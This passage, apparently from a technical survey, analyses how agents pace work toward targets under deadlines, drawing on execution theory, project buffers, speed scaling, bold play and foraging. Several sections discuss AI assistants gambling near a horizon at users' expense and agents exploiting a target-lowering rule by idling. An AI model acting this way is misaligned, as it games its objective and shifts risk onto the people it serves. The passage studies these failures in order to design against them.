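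An agent with a capacity limit should also work earlier. Suppose it has two days left and ten apples to go, and overnight it is equally likely to lose four apples or gain four. Without a limit, it should harvest five today. With a limit of six a day, a bad night after a harvest of five leaves nine to go, so the agent ends up three short. If the loss is the sum of each day's harvest squared plus ten times the square of the shortfall, the expected loss is 88.5 for harvesting five today and 74 for harvesting six. The agent should therefore harvest six today, even though the average forecast implies only five a day.

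Planning on averages can go badly wrong when the conditions don't hold. Another set of lecture notes, also called *Certainty equivalence*, gives small examples in which a planner who relies on the average incurs nearly three times the lowest possible cost.

### A price on unfinished work

Stock traders face a similar choice between a steady pace and an early finish. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, consider a trader who has to sell $X$ shares by time $T$. Selling many shares at once pushes the price down, so the cost of each batch grows roughly with the square of its size. Selling at an even rate keeps the total cost down. But the price of unsold shares can change, and selling quickly reduces that risk.

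The trader minimises the expected cost plus $\lambda$ times its variance, where $\lambda$ measures dislike of risk. If the trader divides the time into equal intervals of length $\tau$, the number of shares left at time $t_j$ should be

$$x_j=X\,\frac{\sinh\big(\kappa(T-t_j)\big)}{\sinh(\kappa T)},\qquad \cosh(\kappa\tau)=1+\frac{\lambda\sigma^2\tau^2}{2\tilde\eta}.$$

Here $\sinh$ and $\cosh$ are the hyperbolic sine and cosine, $\sigma$ is the volatility of the price, and $\tilde\eta$ measures how much fast selling lowers it. The trader sells faster at the start if $\kappa$ is large, which happens when risk matters a lot or when fast selling lowers the price only slightly. The pace becomes even as $\kappa$ approaches zero, and the trader sells almost everything in the first interval as $\kappa$ grows.

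The same formula works for apples. The agent minimizes the sum of its squared daily harvests plus $c$ times the "exposure" shown in the table. Exposure is the number of apples left to pick at the end of each day, squared and summed over the week. This gives $\cosh\kappa=1+c/2$.

| Price $c$ | Harvest, days 1 to 7 | Sum of squares | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 28 | 364 |
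| 0.02 | 2.48, 2.25, 2.07, 1.92, 1.82, 1.75, 1.71 | 28.5 | 313 |
| 0.1 | 3.89, 2.88, 2.16, 1.65, 1.31, 1.10, 1.00 | 34.8 | 197 |
| 0.3 | 5.86, 3.42, 2.00, 1.18, 0.72, 0.47, 0.36 | 52.2 | 99 |

With a price of 0.02, the agent reduces its exposure by 14% and its sum of squares rises by less than 2%. Almgren and Chriss show more generally that a small shift from an even pace towards earlier work reduces risk in proportion to the shift, while the cost rises only with its square. They therefore consider a strictly even pace never quite optimal for anyone who cares at all about risk.

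The half-life of a trade, $1/\kappa$, is the time in which the remaining amount shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 when the deadline is far away. It doesn't depend on the deadline. With a price of 0.1, the apple agent's half-life is about 3.2 days, so even with thirty days available it would collect almost 90% of its apples in the first week. Extending the deadline beyond a few half-lives hardly changes the plan.

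The trader can fix the whole schedule in advance, because past price changes don't predict future ones in this model. Recalculating halfway through gives the same plan for the rest. Under other objectives, reacting to price changes can give better results. In *Optimal Adaptive Execution* (Lorenz and Almgren, 2011), the best strategies trade faster when the price moves in the trader's favour, which spends part of the gain on reducing risk.

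The share-selling model differs from the apple case because its trader always sells the planned amount. The formula therefore doesn't give the probability that an agent will miss its target when its actions can fail. A designer would have to choose $c$ by simulating such failures.

### Why projects have one large buffer instead of many small ones

Project managers usually protect the deadline by adding some extra time to the estimate for each task. In his business novel *Critical Chain* (1997), the management writer Eli Goldratt introduced critical chain scheduling, a method that takes this extra time out of the tasks and pools it.

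*On the merits and pitfalls of critical chain scheduling* (Herroelen and Leus, 2000) describes the argument that much of the extra time in task estimates is wasted. People commonly give estimates that they expect to meet 80% to 90% of the time. By Parkinson's law, work then expands to fill the time allowed. People also concentrate their effort at the end of a task because they know there is time to spare, which Goldratt's followers call the student syndrome. If someone does finish early, the next person often isn't ready to start, so delays carry over to later tasks but the time saved is lost.

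The SED agent is a clear example of student syndrome. Given eight days instead of seven, it idles for one more day and still succeeds only 72.9% of the time. When day 7 is a reserve hidden from the agent, so that it believes the deadline is day 6, it succeeds 94.8% of the time. The buffer helps only if the agent does not plan to use it. Even then, the agent harvests six apples a day at the end.

A critical chain plan uses short estimates that people are expected to meet only about half the time. The critical chain is the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, either because one needs another's result or because both need the same worker or machine. All of its safety time goes into a *project buffer* between the last task and the promised date. Smaller *feeding buffers* go where other chains join the critical one. Tasks have no due dates, and people on the critical chain start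 each task as soon as the previous one is done.

Pooling slack makes sense even without Parkinson's law. If delays are independent, the tasks are unlikely to all run late, so a shared reserve can be smaller than the sum of the individual ones. For the same reason, an insurer needs less than the full value of all the houses it insures.

### How large should the pooled buffer be?

The usual rule makes the buffer half as long as the chain. The root-square rule needs a safe estimate $S_i$ and a short estimate $A_i$ for each task:

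$$B_{\text{half}}=\tfrac12\sum_i A_i,\qquad B_{\text{root}}=\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-A_i)^2}.$$

Suppose a planner has nine tasks in a row, each with a safe estimate of ten days, and removes five days of safety from each. The chain then takes 45 days. The half rule adds a buffer of 22.5 days, so the promised date is day 67.5. The root-square rule adds $\sqrt{9\times 25}=15$ days, so the promised date is day 60. If every task kept its own safety, the promised date would be day 90.

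With four such tasks, both rules give ten days. With 36 tasks, the half rule gives 90 days and the root-square rule only 30. Herroelen and Leus warn that under the half rule a two-year project could end up with a year-long buffer, and that a company that plans this way may lose the contract. But the root-square rule assumes that delays are independent. If one unreliable supplier holds up all nine tasks, the delays add up, and the project might need the full 45 days of safety that the planner removed.

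The choice of short estimate also matters. Goldratt recommended the median, the duration a task is equally likely to exceed or not. But a task can usually run over by more than it can finish early, so the average is longer than the median. Suppose each of the nine tasks takes five days with probability 0.6 and ten days with probability 0.4. The median is five days but the average is seven, so the project takes 63 days on average, longer than the 60 days planned under the root-square rule. The project would meet that rule's date only 48% of the time, and the half rule's date 73% of the time. If the planner starts from the average instead, the root-square buffer is nine days, and the project finishes by day 72 about 90% of the time. Herroelen and Leus also found in simulations that averages give the safest estimates.

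A planner with good data can skip these rules of thumb and choose the probability of finishing on time directly. *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* (2026) gives each operation several possible planned durations, each with a level $\alpha$, so that the operation finishes within the planned time with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A safer duration takes up more of the operating room's capacity, so the scheduler picks a level for each operation.

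### Watching the buffer

During the project, the manager tracks how much of the buffer has gone to delays. *Critical Chain Project Scheduling* (Herroelen, Leus and Demeulemeester, 2001) describes a version that divides the buffer into three zones. The manager does nothing in the green zone, prepares a response in the yellow zone, and acts in the red zone.

Fixed zones can mislead, because losing five days of buffer is more serious early in a project than near its end. Herroelen and colleagues prefer to recalculate the required buffer as work proceeds. In the example with nine tasks and a 15-day buffer, suppose delays have used five days, leaving ten. If only two tasks are done, the root-square rule requires $5\sqrt7\approx 13.2$ days for the other seven, and the manager should worry. If seven tasks are done, the last two require only about 7.1 days, so the remaining buffer is larger than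 necessary.

An apple agent could monitor its slack in the same way. Eight apples of slack is plenty on the last two days but rather little on the first.

### Does critical chain scheduling work?

Herroelen and Leus accept the idea of pooling safety but think the method makes scheduling look too easy. Goldratt held that it hardly matters how the planner resolves conflicts over shared workers, since the effect on the project's length is less than half of the project buffer. In a small example by Herroelen and colleagues, different scheduling programs produced plans of seven to nine periods for the same project and did not all identify the same critical chain. With the half rule's buffer added, the promised delivery would come after 11 periods under the seven-period plan and after 14 under the nine-period plan.

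Buffers can also fail to warn of a delay, or absorb it, when two tasks need the same machine. Herroelen and colleagues describe a project in which one task runs slightly late and uses so little of its feeding buffer that the buffer stays in the green zone. But the late task is still occupying a machine that another task needs, and delaying that task immediately holds up the critical chain.

To test the method, Herroelen and Leus simulated 110 standard test projects with 7 to 50 tasks each. They ran each of 32 combinations of rules five times per project. The half rule could seriously overestimate the buffer needed, and the root-square rule's advantage grew with project size. An exact scheduling method shortened projects by about 4.5% compared with a simple priority rule. Recalculating the schedule regularly also helped when the critical tasks had to stay in their original order.

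That last result contradicts the method's advice to leave the plan alone unless the project is in serious trouble. Leach, an advocate of critical chain scheduling, defended the advice with an experiment by the statistician W. Edwards Deming, in which someone drops marbles through a funnel at a target. If they move the funnel after every miss, the marbles scatter more widely than if they leave it in place. Leach argued that a manager who reacts to every delay makes the same mistake. Herroelen and colleagues reply that dropping marbles repeats the same process many times, whereas each task in a project happens once. A delay changes the remaining work, so it gives the manager useful information. This seems right for calculating a plan, and it applies to an agent that loses nothing by replanning. Leach's argument is stronger for people, who may lose focus if their priorities keep changing, and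 Herroelen and colleagues concede that rescheduling is sometimes undesirable for organisational reasons.

The simulations can't show whether the method works in practice. They draw each task's duration from a probability distribution, and no simulated worker slows down because there is time to spare. So they test the scheduling rules but not the claims about Parkinson's law and the student syndrome, which are the main reason for removing due dates.

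Companies such as Lucent Technologies and Harris Semiconductor have reported successes with the critical chain method, but other accounts describe failures. Success stories don't show how the same projects would have gone with ordinary planning, and companies are more likely to publicise good results. *Teaching Critical Chain Project Management*, a survey for business-school teachers, says the method is worth teaching because it makes students think about behaviour, not because there is "formal scientific proof of its merit". Another review, *Critical chain project management*, recommends further study of when companies should use the method and what they would gain. Some practitioners also doubt that the buffers are new. In *Critical path, or chain, or both?*, one argues that a traditional plan can express them as float, or spare time in the schedule.

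### Work that arrives unannounced

An agent may also need slack for jobs that it doesn't know about yet. Yao, Demers and Shenker, whose method of scheduling the most crowded interval first needs the full list of jobs, also proposed two rules for a processor that learns of each job only when it arrives. Abousamra, Bunde and Pruhs (2013), in *An Experimental Comparison of Speed Scaling Algorithms with Deadline Feasibility Constraints*, describe them as follows:

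- *Average Rate* spreads each job evenly between its arrival and its deadline, and adds up the speeds of all current jobs.
- *Optimal Available* calculates the best schedule for the jobs it knows about, as if no others will arrive, and recalculates whenever one does.

Suppose the apple agent has its usual fourteen apples to collect in seven days. On the morning of day 5, someone asks for six more by the end of day 6. Average Rate adds three apples a day to the existing two, so the agent harvests 2, 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 and 2. Optimal Available postpones some of the original apples to day 7, so the agent harvests 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4. An agent that had known about the extra order from the start would have harvested 3 apples on each of days 5 and 6 and 2.8 on every other day. The sums of the squared daily harvests are 70, 64 and 57.2, respectively.

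Computer scientists compare such rules by their competitive ratio, which is the largest possible ratio between a rule's cost and the cost of the best schedule with full knowledge. In the example the ratios are about 1.22 and 1.12, but much worse cases exist. If power grows with speed to the power $\alpha$, the proven limits are

$$\text{Average Rate: } 2^{\alpha-1}\alpha^\alpha,\qquad \text{Optimal Available: } \alpha^\alpha.$$

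With squared costs, the bound is 8 for Average Rate and 4 for Optimal Available. With cubed costs, the bounds are 108 and 27. *A Novel Prediction Setup for Online Speed-Scaling* (Antoniadis, Jabbarzade Ganje and Shahkarami, 2021) reports that the bound for Optimal Available is tight and the one for Average Rate is essentially tight. Bamas and colleagues show that if all jobs have equally long windows, Average Rate's cost is at most $2^\alpha$ times the optimum, which is 4 times with squared costs and 8 times with cubed costs.

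Optimal Available assumes that no more work is coming, so if jobs keep arriving it will have worked too slowly at first. A rule called qOA corrects for this by multiplying Optimal Available's speed by a constant $q>1$, so that it runs faster than the known jobs require. If power grows with the cube of speed and $q\approx1.67$, qOA uses at most about 11 times the minimum energy, while the bound for Optimal Available is 27 times.

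In the apple example, where the agent updates its pace once a day, a factor of 1.2 lowers the sum of squares from 64 to 62.1, but a factor of 1.5 raises it to 64.9. The best amount of extra speed depends on how much work is still to come. Abousamra and colleagues also found this when they tested the rules on requests to a US Environmental Protection Agency web server, with artificial deadlines added. The best $q$ was typically around 4 or higher for fairly steady workloads, but close to 1 for very spiky workloads and for those in which every job had the same time allowance.

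With $q$ fixed at 1.5, qOA used the least energy in their comparison, followed by Optimal Available, Average Rate and a rule called BKP. This order matched the ranking by worst-case bounds. The researchers had expected BKP to use the least energy because it also takes the recent past into account, but it sometimes ran fast after a busy period even though little work was left. These tests used a single day of traffic and a simplified processor, so the ranking may not hold for other workloads or processors.

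No rule can remove the penalty for not knowing the future. Without forecasts, no deterministic rule can have a competitive ratio below $e^{\alpha-1}/\alpha$, which is about 2.5 when the exponent $\alpha$ is 3. Antoniadis and colleagues point out that the proof uses jobs with a common deadline, which is the apple agent's situation if new orders keep coming in during the week.

Forecasts can help, but an agent that trusts them completely may miss deadlines when they are slightly wrong. Antoniadis and colleagues give their algorithm a forecast of each job's arrival time and deadline. The algorithm trims a fraction $\lambda$ from both ends of each predicted window and plans within what remains. The plan still works as long as no forecast is off by more than that fraction of the window. If power grows as speed to the power $\alpha$, trimming multiplies energy use by at most $1/(1-2\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$.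 With $\alpha = 2$, trimming 10% from each end adds at most 25%. The algorithm also reserves part of every time slot for work that the forecast got wrong. Bamas and colleagues, who studied forecasts of the amount of work instead, proved that an algorithm can't be optimal when the forecasts are perfect and also keep a guarantee when they are arbitrarily bad.

### When the deadline itself is uncertain

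Sometimes an agent knows how much it has to do but not how long it has. In *Robust Online Speed Scaling With Deadline Uncertainty*, Reddy and Vaze (2016) study the extreme case, in which each job has a hidden deadline and disappears without warning. Every job takes one time slot and earns a fixed reward if the server finishes it in time. The server can do $k$ jobs in the same slot, but this uses, for example, $k^2$ units of energy.

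The rule compares the best profit possible with hindsight to the profit the server makes, and picks the number of jobs that keeps this ratio lowest under the worst-case deadlines. Suppose ten jobs are waiting, each pays 10, and doing n jobs in one slot costs n². Considering only the current slot, the server should do five, for a profit of 50 − 25 = 25. But those five might have had no deadline, while the other five were about to expire. The server could then have done the expiring jobs now for 25 and the rest later, one at a time, for 45. That makes 70, or 2.8 times as much. If the server does three jobs now, it makes 21, and the best result with hindsight is 27 + 25 = 52, or about 2.5 times as much. Three gives the lowest ratio, so the rule picks three.

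Reddy and Vaze prove that the best competitive ratio a deterministic rule can have without knowing the deadlines is about 2.62 with squared energy costs, and never more than 3 with steeper power laws. The best known rule for visible deadlines has a ratio of 2. Hidden deadlines therefore make the worst case only moderately worse, at least when the agent can earn something from each job separately. These guarantees don't cover an agent that needs all fourteen apples and gets no credit for thirteen.

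An agent can plan for an early end if it can estimate the probability. Suppose the orchard has a 2% chance of closing for good after each day, and closing brings a penalty of five times the square of the number of apples still missing. Each day then adds an expected penalty of about 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 times that square, and this 0.1 is the $c$ in the share-trading formula. The exact solution starts with 3.81 apples on day 1, compared with 3.89 from the formula. A daily penalty on unfinished work is therefore a reasonable shortcut for an agent whose deadline might come early, as long as the risk is small and about the same every day.

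## When does looking ahead make an agent gamble near the deadline?

An agent that looks ahead may still gamble at the end of the week if it is maximising its chance of hitting the target. Suppose it is the last day and the agent is two apples short of its target of fourteen. It has time for only one tree. A safe tree gives one apple for certain, and a risky tree gives two with probability 0.4 or none otherwise. The risky tree yields only 0.8 apples on average, so an agent that maximises the expected Total picks the safe one. But the safe tree would leave the agent one apple short, so it picks the risky tree if it is maximising its chance of reaching fourteen.

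Neither agent has made a mistake. The second puts no value on a near miss, so thirteen apples are no better to it than twelve, and it loses nothing by giving up the certain apple.

With more days left, looking ahead makes this agent gamble sooner. Suppose it has three days, needs four apples, and visits one of the two trees each day. Safe picking would leave it one apple short. If it picks safely for two days and gambles on the third, it succeeds 40% of the time. If it gambles on the first day and wins, it can collect the other two apples safely. If it loses, it has a 16% chance of winning on both remaining days. Gambling on the first day therefore gives it a 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 49.6% chance of success, so it should gamble straight away. With five days left and six apples to go, the same policy succeeds 54.2% of the time.

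Under this policy, the agent gambles on the risky tree whenever safe picking would fall short of the target, and stops once it has caught up. A buffer therefore helps, because an agent ahead of schedule has no reason to gamble.

### Bold play

Gamblers face the same problem when they need a certain sum and the odds are against them. Suppose a gambler has five coins, needs ten, and wins each even-money bet with probability 0.4. Betting everything at once succeeds 40% of the time. Betting one coin at a time, until the gambler has either ten coins or none, succeeds only 11.6% of the time.

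Each bet loses a fifth of the stake on average. If the gambler stakes $S$ coins in total on average and always ends with ten coins or none, the chance of success is

$$P=\frac{5-0.2\,S}{10}.$$

The single large bet stakes five coins. The small bets stake an average of about 19 coins in total because the gambler wins and loses the same coins many times, so more of the money goes to the house.

Dubins and Savage proved in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965) that no strategy beats bold play in an unfavourable game of this kind. Bold play means staking everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less.

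In a favourable game, small bets are more likely to reach the target if there is enough time. If the gambler wins each bet with probability 0.6, betting one coin at a time succeeds 88% of the time, compared with 60% for the single large bet. With only five bets left, however, a gambler who bets one coin at a time has to win all five, which happens 7.8% of the time. A deadline can therefore force large bets even when the odds are good.

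### An investor with a deadline

Investors usually have the odds on their side, since shares tend to rise over time. Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, worked out how an investor should divide money between shares and a safe asset to maximize the chance of reaching a given wealth by a fixed date. In the simplest case, with a single share, the best policy leaves the investor with either the goal or nothing. The result is the same as buying a digital option, which pays a fixed sum only if the share price ends above a certain level.

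Suppose the safe asset pays no interest. With wealth $x$, goal $G$ and time $\tau$ left, the amount to hold in the share is

$$\frac{G}{\sigma\sqrt{\tau}}\;\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(x/G)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the share's volatility, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The share's expected return does not appear in the formula. Because of the $\sqrt\tau$ in the denominator, the position grows without limit as time runs out, unless wealth gets close to the goal or to zero.

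An investor who has 90% of the goal a year before the deadline should put 98% of the money in a share with a volatility of 20% a year. If the investor is still at 90% with a month left, the right position is 3.4 times the investor's wealth, and on the last trading day it is about 15 times, nearly all of it borrowed. If the share's expected return is 5% a year, this last-day bet succeeds about 90% of the time and otherwise loses everything, whereas not betting would keep 90% of the goal for certain.

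A real investor would reach borrowing limits well before this. But the investor in the model takes the most extreme actions at the end, despite looking ahead perfectly and having a favourable investment.

### Birds that must survive the night

A small bird in winter has to store enough energy by dusk to survive the night. In 1981 the biologist David Stephens derived a rule for choosing between two food sources with the same average yield, one steadier than the other. Suppose the bird's reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and it needs at least $R$. It then survives with probability

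$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

If $\mu$ is one unit above $R$, a standard deviation of one unit gives an 84% chance of survival and a standard deviation of two units gives 69%. If $\mu$ is one unit below $R$, the chances are 16% and 31%. The bird should therefore choose the steadier source when it expects to have enough and the more variable one when it doesn't. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule.

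In Stephens's model, the bird chooses once and sticks to its choice. Houston and Rosenström (2023) point out in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* that the rule also holds for a bird that can switch during the day. At every moment, it should take the variable source if it expects to fall short at dusk. The apple agent with the two trees follows the same policy, except that its risky tree also has a lower average.

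The first experiments supported the rule. Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos*, tested four small birds in aviaries. One feeding station always gave the same number of seeds, and the other gave one of two amounts with equal probability, averaging the same number. In each test, a bird had 24 learning trials and then chose 25 times. Caraco counted a preference if the bird picked one station at least 18 times.

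| Feeding rate | Preferred constant | No preference | Preferred variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than the bird needed | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Roughly what it needed | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Less than it needed | 0 | 1 | 19 |

An earlier experiment by Caraco and colleagues with yellow-eyed juncos had found the same switch within individual birds.

The hungry birds' choices are harder to explain than they seem, however, because the experiment did not put them in a situation where the rule clearly favours gambling. After four hours without food, a junco needed 602 seeds by the end of the day to keep its weight. It received 60 an hour for at most four and a half hours, or 270 seeds in total. Even if every variable reward had been the larger amount, the bird would have had at most 540, still short of 602. The juncos may have needed fewer than 602 to survive the night, since they could use up some fat, and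 they couldn't know that the feeding rate would stay low.

Later experiments mostly failed to find the switch. Houston and Rosenström report that in a 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden, only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted change when experimenters varied the animals' energy budget. The order of choices doesn't fit the rule well either. After a bad result from the variable source, an animal that was already behind is further behind, so under the rule it should never switch to the steady one. Yet monkeys and people often switch after a loss. In a more recent experiment, *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable patches when food was a short trip away and were indifferent when the trip was long. The change was in the predicted direction, but the rats never came to prefer the variable patches.

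*On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (Lim, Wittek and Parkinson, 2015) defends the rule by considering how much a wrong choice reduces a bird's chance of survival. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the variable source gives a standard deviation of 0.33. A bird that expects reserves of 1.1 lowers its chance of survival by 38 percentage points if it picks the variable source instead of a completely steady one. At 1.5 it loses 6.5 points, and at 2.3 practically nothing. Natural selection would then put little pressure on birds far above or far below the threshold to choose correctly, so indifference in such birds is not evidence against the rule. This is a fair point, but it makes the rule harder to test and weakens the support from Caraco's hungry juncos, which had a strong preference although they were far below their requirement.

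The rule's mathematics is sound, and Houston and Rosenström also think the better objections to it are empirical. The weak evidence from animals matters little for an artificial agent, because a program that maximises the probability of success will follow the rule as exactly as its model allows, even if animals don't calculate their chance of survival at all.

### Agents that can run out of resources

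An agent can also gamble without a target, if it can't lose more than it has. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a survival bandit. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs, such as slot machines. In a survival bandit, the payoffs change the agent's budget, and the agent must stop for good when it reaches zero.

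With budget $b$ at step $t$, the value of acting optimally from then on is

$$v_t(b)=\max_a\Big\{\mathbb E\big[\max(-b,R_a)\big]+\sum_{b'>0}P(b'\mid b,a)\,v_{t+1}(b')\Big\},$$

where $R_a$ is the payoff of action $a$. The first term cuts off losses at the current budget, which favours risky actions. The second term counts future payoffs only if the agent survives, which favours safe ones.

Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. A satisfied user adds 10 to the budget, a neutral user adds 1, a dissatisfied user subtracts 20, and a very dissatisfied user subtracts 100.

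| Action | Possible payoffs | Average payoff | Average as the agent sees it with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

If only one round is left, the assistant gives the extreme answer. A loss of 100 is no worse for the assistant than a loss of 20, since either one ends the conversation. The user, who bears the full loss, would be better off with the moderate answer.

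With a large enough budget, the agent takes the action with the highest average payoff. With a small budget and many steps left, it tends to choose whatever keeps it going, because it has a lot of future payoff to lose. With a small budget and few steps left, it gambles. The horizon can have to be surprisingly long before caution is the best choice. In the assistant example, the best policy stops using the extreme answer only when the horizon is somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. Asking for more detail adds only one unit a round, so building a safe budget that way takes about twenty rounds in which the assistant could have earned much more.

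The researchers also gave a simpler game to five language models, all since superseded. A player starts with one dollar and chooses in each round between a certain dollar and an even chance of winning or losing ten dollars. With three rounds to play, gambling first gives an average final wealth of $6.88, against $6.50 for taking the safe dollar first. With ten rounds, taking the safe dollar first is better, and all five models did so. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models gambled when the prompt let them think at length and took the safe dollar when it told them to answer quickly. The two models without reasoning took the safe dollar.

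Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a statistical test. The prompt also told the models to be rational and maximise expected returns, so those that gambled were doing the task correctly. The result suggests that better planning can lead a model to gamble when its goal already favours gambling, but it doesn't suggest that the models have a preference for risk.

A larger penalty for the worst outcome doesn't help here, because an assistant with a budget of 10 loses 10 whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000. Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding an alternative that can't lead to the bad outcome. In the last round, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user would make the assistant ask for more detail, but the user would then get an action worth 1 instead of the moderate answer worth 7. The designer also can't always find such an alternative. If the assistant could choose only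 between the moderate and extreme answers, a bonus for satisfied users wouldn't help, because the extreme answer satisfies them more often.

They also suggest making the agent plan for a longer period. A household robot could do this too, because apples missing this week add to next week's target. If the robot takes later weeks into account, thirteen apples are better than twelve, and a failed gamble leaves it more apples to collect the next week. Houston and Rosenström make a similar point about birds that have to survive several nights. But planning further ahead takes more computation, can make the agent too cautious, and doesn't help if the task ends at the deadline.

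### Goals that give less reason to gamble

A designer can instead change the goal. The table compares several versions of the goal, using the earlier example of the last day with the two trees. An agent that can choose between the trees at random uses the probabilities that best serve its goal.

| Goal | Visits the risky tree | Average harvest | Reaches fourteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of fourteen | 100% | 0.80 | 40% |
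| Nine tenths of the highest chance | 90% | 0.82 | 36% |
| Highest chance, with a variance of at most 0.5 | 51% | 0.90 | 20% |
| Highest expected Total | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Target lowered to thirteen | 0% | 1 | 0% |

The aspiration algorithm can aim for a set probability of success instead of the highest one. To do this, the designer sets Delta to 1 for ending in a desirable state and 0 otherwise, so that the expected Total equals the probability of success. Aiming for a set probability hardly helps an agent that is already behind, as the second row shows, because it can succeed only by using the risky tree.

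Accepting a lower chance of success helps much more at the start of the week. In the earlier example of failing harvests, the highest possible chance of success is 99.98%, but reaching it requires an agent that can finish in three successful harvests. If the designer asks for only 98%, the agent can plan for 2.33 apples a day with one day of buffer. The designer accepts a slightly higher risk of failure in return for much smaller actions. But the agent could also meet the 98% requirement by working as hard as it can in most weeks and doing nothing in the rest, so it still needs a safety criterion to choose between such policies.

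An agent that aims for an expected Total of fourteen gets as close as it can, which here means taking the safe tree. It gives up a 40% chance of full success, which is a real loss if thirteen apples are useless. It is also indifferent to risk when the target is within reach. If it needed only 0.8 apples on average, the risky tree would do just as well as visiting the safe tree four times out of five.

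Widening the aspiration to an interval, such as 13 to 15 apples, gives the agent more room. But if the designer asks for the highest chance of ending inside the interval, the agent still gambles when it is further behind. It now picks safely with twelve apples but gambles with eleven. The designer also gives up some precision every week, even when nothing goes wrong.

The harvest from the risky tree has a variance of 0.96, so limiting the variance to 0.5 stops the agent from always going there, though it can still go about half of the time. A limit of zero would rule out the gamble, but a storm that the agent can't prevent also adds to the variance, so a strict limit may be impossible to meet. A variance limit also penalizes a lucky surplus as much as a shortfall, and the agent has to look ahead to calculate the variance.

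The agent could receive a penalty for each missing apple, which gives a near miss some value. If the penalty per apple is fixed, the safe tree leads to a penalty of one unit and the risky tree to 1.2 on average, so the agent chooses the safe tree.

This works because the risky tree has the lower average, but it would not stop Browne's investor from gambling. Every dollar below the goal would then count the same, and dollars that arrive when the share does well cost the least relative to their likelihood. The investor should therefore choose the digital option again, buying as many of those dollars as possible, up to the goal, and leaving nothing for the cases where the share does badly.

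To keep an agent from gambling near the deadline, the penalty has to rise faster than the shortfall. *Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) extends Browne's problem to different degrees of risk aversion by averaging powers of the shortfall. When the shortfall is squared, the investor from the earlier example holds about 1.25 times the missing amount in the share, or 14% of total wealth, and this no longer grows as the deadline approaches. But the target then stops being strict. An agent that minimises the sum of its squared harvests and the squared shortfall stops at 12.25 apples instead of fourteen. If the squared shortfall counts a hundred times as much, the agent misses the target by only 0.02 apples.

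The economist Reinhard Selten proposed that people with several goals adjust their aspirations step by step, raising one if some option meets them all and lowering one if no option does. An apple agent could likewise lower its target from fourteen to thirteen once no safe action can reach fourteen.

Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, built this idea into a small model that checks the actions an AI agent proposes. If no option meets every aspiration, the model lowers one designated goal, such as speed, by one step. It never goes below certain fixed floors, and if every option would break one, it refuses them all. In a test suite with only harmful options, it refused all 80 sets. Across 352 security tests it was right 83% of the time, compared with 78% for a similar model that had the policy written into its prompt. On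 another 200 cases it was right 81.5% of the time and the similar model 85.5%. In one suite, it also refused 29% of the cases that contained a safe option. These tests involve conflicts between goals but no deadline, so they provide little evidence about when an agent should give up on a target.

An agent that lowers its target too early gives up weeks in which it could still have met the original target. An agent that looks ahead can also exploit the rule that an unreachable target drops to whatever the agent can still reach. If it knows this rule and minimises the sum of its squared harvests, its best plan is to idle all week, which leaves both the target and the sum at zero.

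A penalty for each apple taken off the target prevents this. With a penalty of 2, the agent harvests one apple a day and ends with seven, and with a penalty of 4 or more it harvests all fourteen. Alternatively, a person could decide when to lower the target, as long as the agent can't count on it.

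## How do today's AI agents handle numerical targets and time limits?

The apple agents described so far calculate their actions from a known model of the week. Most AI agents today instead learn their behavior from data, and many run on a language model that receives its target and deadline as text. Researchers have seen such agents overshoot bounded targets, stop early and break rules under pressure. They know much less about when in an episode an agent takes its most extreme actions.

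### Agents that take a target as an input

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed upside-down reinforcement learning in 2019. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible. In the upside-down version, the agent receives a command, such as to earn a total reward of 14 within 7 steps. It trains on recorded episodes. For any stretch of an episode, it learns to predict the first action from the starting state, the total reward earned over the stretch and the number of steps it lasted.

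After each step, the agent updates its command. If it has to get fourteen apples in seven days and picks three on the first day, its next command is to get eleven in six days. The aspiration algorithm does the same subtraction when the environment is predictable. Decision transformers, introduced in 2021, work similarly, using the type of neural network behind language models. The original version receives the amount of reward still to be earned, but not the time left to earn it.

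The command doesn't specify a pace, so the agent copies the pace in the recordings it learned from. Suppose the recordings come from an agent that picked a whole number between −6 and 6 at random each day. An agent that learned their statistics perfectly would follow each of the 965,644 schedules that add up to fourteen with equal probability. It would harvest two apples a day on average, but in 73% of weeks it would harvest six on at least one day. If the recordings came from an agent that left everything to the last three days, the new agent would too.

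Chance can also make the result differ from the command. On the last day in the earlier example, the safe tree gives one apple, and the risky tree gives two with probability 0.4 and otherwise none. In every recording with two apples, the agent went to the risky tree, so an agent told to get two apples goes there and fails 60% of the time. An agent told to get no apples also goes there, because the safe tree never gave zero, and it ends up with two apples 40% of the time. Paster, McIlraith and Ba described this problem in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) and addressed it by training on the average return of similar episodes instead of each episode's own return.

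### Learning to hit a target by trial and error

In 2023, an internship project supervised by Heitzig adapted Q-learning to bounded targets. Q-learning is a standard method in which an agent learns by trial and error what return to expect from each action.

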